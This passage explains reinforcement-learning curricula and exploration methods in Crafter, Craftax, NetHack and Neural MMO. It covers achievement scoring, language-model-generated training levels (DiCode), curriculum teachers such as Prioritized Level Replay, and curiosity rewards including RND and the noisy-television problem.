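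Each episode takes place in a new world of 64×64 squares, and the agent sees only the area around it. It has to keep up its food, water and rest, which fall over time, because it starts losing health when any of them reaches zero. Zombies roam the grassland, especially at night, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. The episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for every point of health lost and gains 0.1 for every point recovered. Health is capped at nine points, so these health rewards never change the total by more than 0.9.

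Unlike a reward for every step alive, this one gives an agent almost nothing for sitting in a hole, where it would also run out of food and water. Dying carries no separate penalty, so an agent at full health that unlocks one last achievement and dies doing so still gains a net 0.1. Survival matters mainly because it gives the agent time to unlock more achievements.

Many achievements depend on earlier ones. Getting a diamond, for example, takes much the same steps as in *Minecraft*. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, describes the achievements as a technology tree of depth 7. Other achievements, such as drinking water or defeating a zombie, need no tools.

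The list can also encourage skills that are not on it. Hafner trained an agent for 50 million steps with DreamerV2, the predecessor of the algorithm that found diamonds in *Minecraft*. The agent learned to dig caves and close the entrances with stones to keep zombies out at night. Sometimes it planted many saplings and defended them until it could eat the fruit. No achievement rewards building a shelter, but an agent that survives the night can unlock more achievements.

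### Measuring progress with 22 success rates

A trainer can measure how often an agent unlocks each achievement and see which skills it lacks. To combine the 22 success rates into one score, Hafner takes their geometric mean, after adding 1 to each percentage so that a single zero doesn't erase the rest:

score = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1,

where sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i in percent. Going from 0% to 1% on diamonds raises the sum by ln 2, or 0.69. Going from 90% to 95% on wood raises it by only 0.05. The score therefore favours agents that learn many different things, while the return favours agents that repeat easy ones reliably.

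The two measures can rank agents differently. The learning agents in this comparison had a million steps of training:

| Player | Score | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Rainbow, an algorithm that learns Q-values, had a higher return than PPO but a lower score. It planted saplings in 94% of episodes but collected stone in only 0.2%, while PPO collected it in 3%. The experts did far better than every agent, but they unlocked all 22 achievements in only five of their 100 games.

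A high success rate doesn't always show skill. An agent that acted at random unlocked "wake up" in 94% of episodes, while the experts unlocked it in 73%. Researchers still rely on the list, even when they give the agent no task reward. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), for example, the agent learns by exploring, but the researchers judge it by the achievements it unlocks.

### Craftax: making dungeons worth the risk

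In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster. A PPO agent could then train for a billion steps in less than an hour, and it earned about 90% of the maximum reward. They therefore built a much harder game, also called Craftax, with nine floors. The floors below the surface include a dungeon and the gnomish mines, and the last one has a boss called the Necromancer. An episode can last 100,000 steps.

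At first, each achievement in Craftax also earned 1. Agents that went down to the dungeon usually died quickly, so they learned to stay away from it. Matthews and colleagues responded by raising the rewards for harder achievements:

| Category | Achievements | Reward for each | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 25 | 1 | Collect wood, eat a cow, make an iron pickaxe |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | Make iron armour, enter the gnomish mines, defeat a gnome warrior |
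| Advanced | 15 | 5 | Enter the sewers, learn a fireball spell |
| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | Enter the ice realm, defeat the Necromancer |

In Craftax, an agent that unlocks every achievement earns a total reward of 226. The reward for each achievement reflects a judgement about how much danger it is worth, whereas an agent trained only to stay alive might be right to avoid the dungeon.

Early successes in Craftax also help the agent reach later ones. The agent earns a point on its first visit to each floor, which it can spend on becoming stronger, more dexterous or better at magic. On the underground floors, it normally has to kill eight monsters before it can use the ladder down.

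Matthews and colleagues' agents learned most of the basic achievements but hardly ever reached the gnomish mines, even after ten billion steps. Existing curriculum methods helped little. As training went on, the strongest agent's return rose, but it defeated fewer zombies because zombies live only on the surface and it was spending more time in the dungeon.

### A language model that writes levels

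Konstantinos Mitsides, Maxence Faldor and Antoine Cully made more progress with DiCode, a method they describe in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. Its language model writes new versions of Craftax as code, guided by what the agent can already do. An earlier system, OMNI-EPIC, also generated environments as code but did not arrange them to prepare an agent for a particular game.

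The archive of levels starts with four that the researchers wrote by hand. Their goals are to collect coal, defeat a zombie, make a wooden pickaxe and "survive". To succeed at the last one, the agent has to eat a cow, drink and wake up from sleep. The researchers thus turned even survival into a task that an agent can finish. New levels come about as follows:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The teacher looks for levels that the agent solves at least half the time and that have no offspring the agent solves 25% of the time or more. It chooses among them in proportion to learnability, p(1 − p). If the agent solves one candidate 60% of the time and another 90%, the teacher picks the first with a probability of 73%.
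2. **Describing a new level.** The language model receives the game's rules, the parent level, the agent's results on it and the agent's success rate for every achievement in the real game. It identifies a skill that is holding the agent back and describes a level that makes one main change to the parent.
3. **Writing the code.** In a second step, the model turns the description into a program. It can change the map, the agent's equipment, the number and strength of monsters, and how fast the agent gets hungry. The goal is a list of achievements.
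4. **Checking the code.** The agent plays each new level briefly, and the software discards any that crash. About 60% of the programs pass.

The agent always spends 20% of its training in the real game, which keeps it from adapting only to the generated levels and provides the success rates that the language model needs. In every second round, 53% of training goes to ten new levels and 27% to five older ones. In the other rounds, the remaining 80% goes to 15 older levels. The teacher chooses the older levels by Prioritized Level Replay, using learnability as the score.

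Four levels from one run show how the curriculum developed:

| Level | Starting conditions | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 112 | On the surface with a stone pickaxe, iron and coal; table and furnace nearby; ladder open | Make iron armour and enter the dungeon |
| 143 | On the surface with a wooden pickaxe, wood and stone; no table, furnace or extra ore; ladder open | The same, but also find coal and iron and place a table and furnace |
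| 287 | As in 143, but with more monsters; the ladder opens after eight kills | Make iron armour, defeat a zombie and a skeleton, and enter the dungeon |
| 532 | In the dungeon with stone tools, one iron and one coal; ladder open; gnomes near the arrival point below | Enter the gnomish mines and defeat a gnome warrior |

The language model created level 143 directly from level 112, removing the table, the furnace and the ore once the agent could make armour with everything at hand. Level 532 lets the agent practise fighting gnomes without first having to survive the surface, much as Sophy practised single corners without driving the rest of the lap.

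### Why completing a goal needed a bonus

The generated levels keep the real game's rewards, so the agent can earn points for any achievement it hasn't already been credited with at the start. This gives it a reason to ignore the goal. Suppose a level asks the agent to make iron armour and enter the dungeon, which together earn 6 points, and the episode ends when it has done both. If the agent could collect another 10 points from easier achievements by staying on the surface, it would lose those points by finishing early. Jena and colleagues found the same problem with constant positive rewards, which can make an agent avoid ending a task.

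An agent that ignores the goal gets little more from the level than from the real game. The success rate is close to zero whether the level is too hard or the agent is collecting wood instead of pursuing the goal, so the language model acting as teacher may make the level easier even when it isn't too hard.

DiCode therefore adds a bonus for completing the goal. The bonus is twice the agent's average return in the real game during the previous round, with a fixed minimum. In the example it is 40 points, far more than the agent could expect from anything else in the level. The bonus grows as the agent improves, so it remains the largest reward.

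This bonus is not potential-based, and it is designed to change which behaviour is best within a level. That does less harm than in an ordinary task because the agent also receives a list of the current level's goals, so it can learn to pursue a narrow goal in one level and all the achievements in the real game. Mitsides and colleagues did not report a run without the bonus, so its effect on the final result is unknown.

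### What the generated levels achieved

The researchers trained agents for two billion steps with each method, in eight separate runs, and tested them on 1,024 new worlds of the real game. DiCode's agents reached an average return of 48.55. The best alternative, at 41.59, was the same kind of agent trained on the ordinary game without a curriculum. The difference was largest for armour and for skills needed underground:

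| Achievement | DiCode | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the gnomish mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The agents still earned only about a fifth of the maximum 226 points, but the curriculum taught them things that ordinary training did not. The test used the real game with its own rewards, so their gains were not limited to the generated levels.

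The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, with five runs for each version:

| Version | Average return |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| New goals, but no changes to the world | 42.82 |
| No parent level or information about the agent | 41.12 |

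Setting goals without changing the world helped very little, even with the bonus. An agent that can't survive in the gnomish mines doesn't learn much from being told to go there, because it needs a version of the game in which it sometimes succeeds.

Without information about the agent, the language model produced levels that were no more useful than ordinary play, even though it still had all the rules and could create any world. This version also had no parent levels to build on, so the experiment doesn't show how much each kind of information contributed.

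Choosing parents at random lowered the average return by only about two points, but the agents almost stopped defeating gnome warriors (0.6%). The average hardly reflects this loss because defeating a warrior earns 3 points, so doing it in 15% of episodes adds only 0.45.

The methods trained for the same number of steps, but a DiCode run took about 32 hours, compared with nine for ordinary training on the same hardware. Ordinary training might have closed some of the gap with the extra time. In later experiments by Zhu, Li and colleagues, the same kind of agent reached 36.63 with one billion steps and 41.91 with two billion, so it was probably still improving.

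### How much the list itself provides

DiCode relies on the achievement list for its levels' goals, for feedback about the agent and for the final score. The language model can invent a world with hardly any food, but it can't make storing food the goal, because no achievement detects that. To use the method in another game, a trainer would need to provide a way to define success there too.

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a curriculum based on the achievement list could work without a language model. The program uses built-in knowledge of recipes, floors and prerequisites to generate practice tasks for the achievements. It records agents' progress in earlier episodes and uses it to give them a head start in new worlds. It also adjusts the difficulty and keeps part of the training in the ordinary game.

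In three runs of two billion steps, the agents reached an average return of 46.70, compared with 41.91 for ordinary training. DiCode achieved slightly less than 46.70 with the 80-billion-parameter model and more with the largest one. The largest model still seems to add some benefit, but a fixed program with expert knowledge can provide much of it. Zhu and colleagues could not clearly identify which part of their program was responsible, because removing either the head starts or the difficulty adjustment left the return about the same.

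They also found that enforcing the order of achievements too strictly can do harm. In one version of DiCode with a smaller language model, an achievement could become a goal only after the agent had reached a 30% success rate on each prerequisite. In the first runs they examined, agents entered the gnomish mines at most 20% of the time, so 27 later achievements stayed locked. Another rule prevented the agent from starting on a deeper floor before it had completed the steps that lead there.

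Agents defeated gnome warriors in 1.6% of episodes with these rules and some related checks, and in 15% without them, but the average returns were almost identical, at 44.0 and 43.9. When Zhu and colleagues removed only the rule about starting floors, the agents in all three runs defeated gnomes more often than any agent trained with the full set of rules. The prerequisites were correct for playing the game, but an agent can practise fighting gnomes before it can reliably reach them.

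### Reaching the next floor or the last one

Programs written by language models now get much further in Craftax than these trained agents. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had coding agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write and improve a program that plays the game by itself. The coding agents could read the source code and restart the game from saved positions, so they had much more help than an agent learning from reward.

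When the coding agents received only the results of whole episodes, the program's average return rose from 56 to 84 in four rounds and then stopped improving. The program reached the last floor in 0.29% of test worlds. Measuring how often it got from each floor to the next raised that share to 10%. After further rounds in which the agents also tested changes from saved mid-game positions, the program reached the last floor in 50% of worlds and defeated the Necromancer in 28%.

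The coding agents' changes that helped the program reach the next floor tended to reduce its chance of reaching the last one. Gallego explains this with two ways of completing an intermediate goal. One succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that it has only a 20% chance of finishing the game from there, so the overall chance of finishing is 18%. The other succeeds 80% of the time but leaves the player well supplied, with a 50% chance of finishing, so the overall chance is 40%.

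A trainer who looked only at the intermediate goal would choose the worse method. Gallego could avoid this because the software detects when the player reaches the last floor, and the coding agents could test each change by playing on from a saved position. In a survival task without a last floor, a trainer could also play on from a saved position, but would first have to decide what to measure and for how long.

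## NetHack and Neural MMO: where automatic curricula brought no lasting gain

Learnability and learning progress are both calculated from a success rate. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods in NetHack and Neural MMO, two large games where the agents had no usable success state. In the August 2025 version, automatic curricula helped agents learn NetHack faster at first, but by the end of training they were no better than agents trained on random games. In Neural MMO, the curricula brought no gain at all.

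### Why the agents had no usable success state

NetHack is a text-based game from 1987. To win, the player must descend through about 50 dungeon levels, which the software generates anew for each game, find the Amulet of Yendor and offer it to a god. Software can detect this offering, so NetHack has a success state. But winning can take a person more than 50,000 steps. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025) note in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that new players typically need months or years to win for the first time, even with guides.

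Sullivan and colleagues' agents never won. A reward for winning would hardly have helped, because the study's discount factor of 0.999 reduces the value of a reward 50,000 steps away to almost zero.

Two-player games avoid this problem. Sullivan (2025) points out in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains* that an agent playing against a copy of itself sees a win in every match, however badly both copies play. A weak agent in NetHack has no opponent to beat and just dies. Sullivan reports that in 2025 the best neural-network agents were still about ten times worse at NetHack than the best hand-written programs.

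*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the language model GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns. It played through a program it had written and could consult NetHack's source code. Three games are too few to estimate a success rate, but if such an agent won a third of its games, winning would have a learnability of about 0.22, compared with 0 for the agents in the Syllabus study, which never won.

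Neural MMO, a game world built for research, has no winning state. It puts 128 agents on one map, where they must find food and water to stay alive. They can also fight, improve their skills, and trade items on a market. In earlier versions, researchers could set the agents' objective only through the reward. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) added a system for giving each agent or team its own task, such as reaching a place or obtaining an item.

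### Testing four kinds of teacher

Sullivan first wanted to use learning progress in NetHack because it had worked for OpenAI in Minecraft. The teacher needed feedback from every copy of the game, which was hard to add to the fast, specialised programs that researchers use to train NetHack agents. Sullivan therefore developed Syllabus, a software library that runs the curriculum separately from the training program.

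Sullivan and colleagues used the library in ten of the Procgen games, Crafter, NetHack and Neural MMO. They tested four methods against domain randomisation: Prioritized Level Replay, learning progress, Sampling for Learnability and OMNI. OMNI adds a language model to learning progress to filter out uninteresting tasks.

In Crafter, the teacher chose named tasks, such as collecting wood. In the other three environments, it chose a seed, a number the software uses to generate a level or map.

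The researchers tuned each method separately for each environment, trying nine combinations of settings for Level Replay, 15 for learning progress and ten for Sampling for Learnability. Badly chosen curriculum settings are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results. However, the learning algorithm's settings came from earlier work on each environment, and settings that suit random levels may not be best for a curriculum.

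The researchers tested all agents on randomly drawn tasks, because a high return during training could just mean the teacher had chosen easy tasks.

| Environment | What the teacher chose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procgen | Level seeds, from a list of 200 per game | Level Replay did better than random choice |
| Crafter | Tasks, from a list of 1,129 | The teachers quickly learned to avoid impossible tasks |
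| NetHack | Game seeds, from a list of 200 | Faster early learning, no benefit at the end |
| Neural MMO | Map seeds, from a list of 128 | No gain |

A NetHack run took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, and the main NetHack experiments took 1,200 hours in total, so there were about 20 runs across all methods. The computing times for Neural MMO also imply about 20 runs. With so few runs, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

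### Where the curricula worked

In Procgen, the Syllabus version of Level Replay closely matched the results of the original program. Learning progress did poorly in Procgen in the 2024 version of the study. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that learning progress may work well only for tasks defined by a reward, like obtaining items in OpenAI's *Minecraft* experiment.

They also found that Level Replay depends on the agent's predictions of its return. When they replaced PPO with a related algorithm that by default updates its predictions less thoroughly, Level Replay did worse than random choice. When they increased the updates to match PPO's, it did only as well as random choice. In a follow-up test, they gave the teacher outdated predictions. Level Replay's advantage over random choice shrank as the delay grew, until almost none was left.

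The Crafter experiment was an easier test for the teachers. The task list contained 105 real tasks, such as collecting nine pieces of coal, and 1,024 impossible ones as distractions. An agent had 300 steps to complete each task and received a reward of 1 for success or -1 for failure.

A teacher that chose at random picked an impossible task about 91% of the time. The automatic teachers soon stopped choosing such tasks, and this alone gave the agent far more practice on possible ones, even without finer judgements of difficulty. Sampling for Learnability did better than learning progress, and adding OMNI's filter to it did not help further. In Crafter, software could check whether the agent had completed each task, so the teachers could use measured success rates.

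### Return in place of a success rate

Sampling for Learnability, learning progress and OMNI need a number between 0 and 1 for each seed. In NetHack and Neural MMO, Sullivan and colleagues calculated it from the agent's average return R:

- **NetHack:** p = R / 1,000
- **Neural MMO:** p = R / 10, using the average return of the most successful of the 128 agents

They set any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. They chose 1,000 and 10 because the agents' average returns came close to these values without exceeding them. They say it isn't clear what the best measure of a successful map is in Neural MMO, and they didn't try any alternative to using the best agent.

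Some invented examples show what can go wrong when a teacher treats this number as a success rate. Suppose one NetHack seed always gives the agent a return of 500. Then p is 0.5 and learnability is 0.25, the highest possible value. In a maze, p = 0.5 means the agent gets out on half of its attempts, so it can learn by comparing its successes with its failures. On this seed, every attempt has the same return, and learnability is 0.25 whether the agent still has much to learn there or nothing at all.

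The value that the trainer divides by can also reverse the order of two seeds:

| Average return on the seed | Learnability when dividing by 1,000 | Learnability when dividing by 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 900 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The teacher ranks the seed with a return of 500 higher when it divides by 1,000 and the other seed higher when it divides by 2,000, although neither the agent nor the game has changed.

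The learnability scores may also be too similar to guide the teacher. If the average returns on all seeds lie between 400 and 600, the scores range only from 0.24 to 0.25. In NetHack, the tuned version of Sampling for Learnability chose seeds in proportion to their scores, so here it would choose almost uniformly.

In Neural MMO, computing p from only the best agent can also hide how badly the others do. If 127 agents have an average return of 1 on a map and one has an average of 9, then p is 0.9, and the teacher would treat the map as nearly mastered.

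The Craftax levels in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* avoid these problems because each has a goal that the agent either completes or doesn't.

Monette and colleagues score seeds based on the spread of their returns, so a seed that always returns 500 would score 0. This method gave them better results in Craftax, but in NetHack a few lucky or unlucky fights could give a seed a high score.

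Replacing success with return can't fully explain the poor results. It should affect curricula based on learning progress less, since a seed that always returns 500 shows no progress. Level Replay, which ranks seeds by the agent's prediction errors and doesn't use return in place of success, also brought no lasting gain.

### Choosing how long counts as surviving

A trainer could instead define success in a survival game as staying alive for a set number of steps. This gives two clear outcomes, but the teacher's choices then depend on the number the trainer picks.

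As an illustration, suppose an agent has a constant 1% risk of dying at each step. Its chance of surviving N steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times. A more skilled agent might have a risk of only 0.1%:

| Task | p at 1% risk | Learnability | p at 0.1% risk | Learnability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survive 50 steps | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Survive 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
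| Survive 500 steps | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

For the weaker agent, surviving 100 steps appears about 35 times as useful to practise as surviving 500, even though both tasks take place in the same world and require the same skills. The agent would survive 500 steps only about once in 150 attempts, so a score based on 20 attempts would probably be 0.

The same problem affects the choice of maps if the trainer applies one threshold to many of them. With a threshold of 50 steps, the teacher would select a map where the agent's risk is 1% over one where it is 0.1%, but with a threshold of 500 steps it would select the safer map.

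### Do seeds and maps control difficulty?

Sullivan and colleagues offer another explanation, which also applies to Level Replay, that the seed may have too little influence on difficulty in long games. In a maze, the seed fixes the walls for the whole attempt, but two NetHack games with the same seed can become very different within a few steps. This makes the agent's predictions of its return, which Level Replay depends on, very unreliable.

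In Neural MMO, a single policy controls all 128 agents, so every agent's opponents change whenever the policy improves. This adds to the difficulty because a teacher may rate a map based on games against earlier versions of the policy. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that a curriculum might work better here if it chose tasks without relying on the current agent's predictions.

A 2023 competition provides further evidence that other agents affect the results. Choe and colleagues first tested each entry in a world where its policy controlled all 128 agents. The winning entry completed 17% of its tasks in this test and 25% when it shared a world with eight other entries. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents can make tasks harder, so a strong policy can score low when it competes only with itself. However, the second test also used different maps, so the opponents may not account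 for the whole difference.

The competition also suggests that maps may matter. Takeru, one of the two winning teams, found that agents' task completion rates differed significantly between maps, so it trained on 1,280 of them. The other winner, Yao Feng, used 1,024. Sullivan and colleagues' teachers had only 128 to choose from.

Both winners responded to the differences between maps by adding variety, and neither reports selecting maps by difficulty, so their results don't show that a better teacher would have helped. Maps could also matter more for the competition's tasks than for the total return in the Syllabus study, because some of those tasks required travelling to a particular place.

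### A hand-made curriculum for Neural MMO

Sullivan and colleagues also designed a curriculum of ten tasks in five stages, which changed what the agents had to do instead of where they did it:

| Stage | Steps to survive | Times to eat; times to drink | Items to harvest; distance to travel | Levels to gain | Items to equip, consume or buy; players to kill (number for each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
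| First | 50 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 150 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 250 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Fourth | 350 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 7 |
| Fifth | 500 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

A completed task earned a total reward of 1, which the agent received gradually as it made progress. For example, an agent that survived 50 of the required 100 steps earned 0.5. Surviving longer than required earned nothing more. The tasks within each stage came in random order. The next stage began when the average return over the last 1,000 episodes reached 0.75, and every agent reached the final stage before training ended.

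Agents can average 0.75 while completing fewer than 75% of their tasks. An agent with a 1% risk of dying at each step would average about 0.78 on "survive 50 steps" but complete the task only 61% of the time. The average also covers all ten tasks, so if they come up equally often, an agent could advance by completing seven, getting halfway through another and making no progress on the last two, and it could reach the final stage without ever buying an item.

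The 2024 version of the study reports that this curriculum did better than Neural MMO's default survival reward on several measures. But the caption to the graphs of these measures mentions only agents trained with the curriculum and agents trained with domain randomisation. The evidence that the curriculum did better than the survival reward is therefore less clear than the evidence that its results differed from those of random tasks.

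Curriculum-trained agents harvested and equipped more weapons and ammunition, and they died from attacks more often. Sullivan and colleagues describe them as more aggressive. Agents trained with domain randomisation didn't learn to earn gold or to kill game-controlled characters.

The aggression is not surprising, since the curriculum rewarded agents for killing up to ten players. Sullivan and colleagues note that agents may starve less often because they have become better at finding food, or because other agents kill them before they run out of it. No single measure of how agents die can distinguish these explanations, so more deaths from attacks don't necessarily mean that agents became worse at surviving.

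### Other attempts to put tasks in order

In the 2024 version of the study, Sullivan and colleagues also trained NetHack agents on seven tasks with different rewards, such as collecting gold, eating and finding the stairs. Agents learned to score points faster when the tasks followed a hand-made sequence than when they were chosen at random. Agents trained with the sequence reached the same final score as agents trained only to score points, but survived significantly longer.

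In the same version, their Level Replay agents scored about as well as agents trained on random seeds but got further down into the dungeon. A player has to go down to win, so this could be progress that the score doesn't reflect.

Ordering tasks from easy to hard can also make an agent worse. Sullivan and colleagues tested this in Cart Pole, a simple simulation in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for as long as possible. The curriculum gradually allowed more difficult starting positions. The agent did well at first but ended up worse than one trained on the full range of positions from the beginning. The task was easy enough that the agent didn't need a curriculum.

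The organisers' standard training program for the Neural MMO competition had 1,297 tasks and gave agents easy ones, such as eating and drinking, more often. The 63 test tasks were mostly harder. Choe and colleagues explain that practising a task such as equipping high-level items would not help an agent that can't yet meet the requirements for using them.

Takeru also tried training in two stages, first with settings that gave agents more reward for difficult tasks, then with the same settings as the test. The team found no overall improvement. It also decided against an option that reduced the harm from hunger and thirst during training. Agents lived longer with this option on, but they were more likely to die in the test, where it was off.

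The two winners used different extra rewards. Takeru rewarded agents for causing new kinds of events, such as using or selling an item, and found that this helped with many tasks. Yao Feng found that reward not very useful and instead rewarded changes in health, experience, armour, damage and gold. They completed 25.2% and 24.9% of tasks, compared with 6.4% for the organisers' agent. Both teams also changed the neural network and other settings, so the extra rewards may have contributed little.

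The competition results support using survival time as a measure of progress. Across 86 entries, the ranking by average lifespan agreed closely with the ranking by tasks completed (correlation 0.91). But these agents had trained on tasks that included fighting, trading and exploring. Agents trained only to survive might live just as long without learning those skills.

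## Curiosity: agents that play without an outside reward

The teachers in NetHack and Neural MMO had to treat an agent's return as a success rate. A trainer can instead leave out the game's score and give the agent an intrinsic reward, which software computes from the agent's own experience. The best-known kind is curiosity, which rewards the agent for seeing things it failed to predict and needs neither a success state nor a score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments.

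### A reward for wrong predictions

At each step, the agent sees a picture xₜ, takes an action aₜ and sees the next picture xₜ₊₁. One neural network, φ, turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers called features. A second network, f, predicts the features of the next picture from the current picture and the action. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

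The second network keeps learning from what the agent sees, so its errors shrink in places the agent has often visited. To keep earning reward, the agent has to find something new.

The choice of features matters. Predicting every pixel worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details made up most of the error. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well. So did "inverse dynamics" features, which come from a network trained to predict the agent's action from the images before and after it. These features mostly describe things the agent can affect.

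Burda and colleagues also hid the end of each episode from the agent. In some games, such as *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, so signaling death would have given the agent a hint about the task. Without that signal, death only sent the agent back to the opening scene, and its return included rewards earned afterward.

### What the curious agents learned

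The environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The curious agent outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games when it used inverse dynamics features, and in 70% when it used random features. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored almost as high as agents trained on the score.

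In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent did much better when the researchers raised the number of game copies running in parallel from 128 to 2,048. It then discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies became so long that the game software broke down.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in these games because designers reward skilled players with new things to see, which amounts to a ready-made curriculum. In *Ice Hockey* and *Atlantis*, however, the curious agent could do worse than random actions. A simulated wilderness might not be designed this way, and an agent could see plenty of new scenery there without learning to store food.

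### Did boredom keep the agents alive?

The curious agents avoided dying even though nothing penalised it. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned the agents to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, for example, running out of lives replaces a complicated pattern of bricks with the familiar full wall.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers observed the behaviour without testing the explanation separately. One test would be to restart some agents in unfamiliar places and see whether they became more careless.

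The explanation should hold when dying sends the agent a long way back through familiar territory. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in new territory and nothing in familiar territory, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its return from staying in new territory is 100. If it must take 200 steps through familiar territory after dying, its return falls to 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13. If it must take only ten, the return is about 90, so dying lowers the return only slightly. In Crafter, where each episode takes place in a new world, dying might even be a quick way to see something new.

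### The noisy television

Chance events can keep a curious agent busy forever if its reward is its squared prediction error. Suppose the agent can flip a coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent practises. At a discount factor of 0.99, flipping forever gives a total reward of 25. A new corridor where the error starts at 1 and halves on every visit gives less than 2, so the agent will stay with the coin.

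Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, because a screen full of static would hold the agent's attention in the same way. Rewarding learning progress avoids the problem in principle. If the agent at first forecasts 0.9, its average squared error is 0.41. When the forecast improves to 0.5, the error falls to 0.25, so the agent earns a total of 0.16 and nothing afterwards.

Burda and colleagues tested how a television affects learning in a curious agent. The agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. It never got there when its only reward was for reaching the goal, but with curiosity added, it usually learned to get there every time. When they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training.

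### Predicting a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, RND, works as follows:

1. A target network with random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers. Its weights never change.
2. A predictor network learns to produce the same numbers from the same picture.
3. The agent's reward is the squared difference between the two outputs for the picture it has just reached.

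The predictor does badly on unfamiliar pictures and well on familiar ones. It doesn't have to predict what happens next, so randomness no longer makes its task impossible. With the coin, it only has to learn the right output for two pictures, heads and tails, and then the reward fades.

The difference was large in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. All the agents in this table also received the game's own rewards:

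| Agent | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Private Eye* | *Pitfall!* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Curiosity about the next picture | 400 | 33 | 0 |
| No curiosity | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Average person | 4,753 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

The agent that predicted the next picture ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and it kept earning reward for that unpredictability, as it would from a noisy television.

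RND didn't solve exploration in general. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the player must open the last two doors to finish the level. The agent therefore has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut, even though opening them brings an immediate reward, and it rarely did so. RND should also have trouble with a screen that shows fresh static at every step, because each picture is new.

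### Rewarding improvement instead of error

Measuring learning progress used to take a lot of computation, which was one reason for inventing RND. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes a method that takes less. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates the error the first would have made before its latest update. The reward is the log of that estimated earlier error minus the log of the current error.

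They tested the method in a simulation of a car in a valley, counting how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an action that froze the car and showed it random numbers. These are averages over five runs:

| Source of the reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
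| Disagreement among several predictors | 91% | 61% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error, inverse dynamics features | 91% | 13% |

Agents rewarded for learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but their lead over agents rewarded for disagreement among predictors was small compared with the variation between runs. Without noise, they explored less than several of the alternatives. Agents using inverse dynamics features did worst with noise, although those features were supposed to filter out irrelevant events. The agent's own action caused the noise, so a filter that keeps what the agent controls would probably keep the noise too.

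No single kind of curiosity has since proved best. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards within one learning system. As a family, curiosity rewards did best when the agent's model of the world also learned to reconstruct what the agent saw, but the best individual combination depended on the experiment. In some visual tasks, agents did best on new tasks when they were rewarded both for what was new in the current episode and for what was new in their whole lifetime.

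The distinction between error and improvement also matters for agents built on language models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) draws four ingredients of curiosity from earlier research: a model that makes predictions, updates to that model from current experience, a reward for the model's improvement, and actions chosen to earn that reward. An agent that only tries many different answers lacks most of these.

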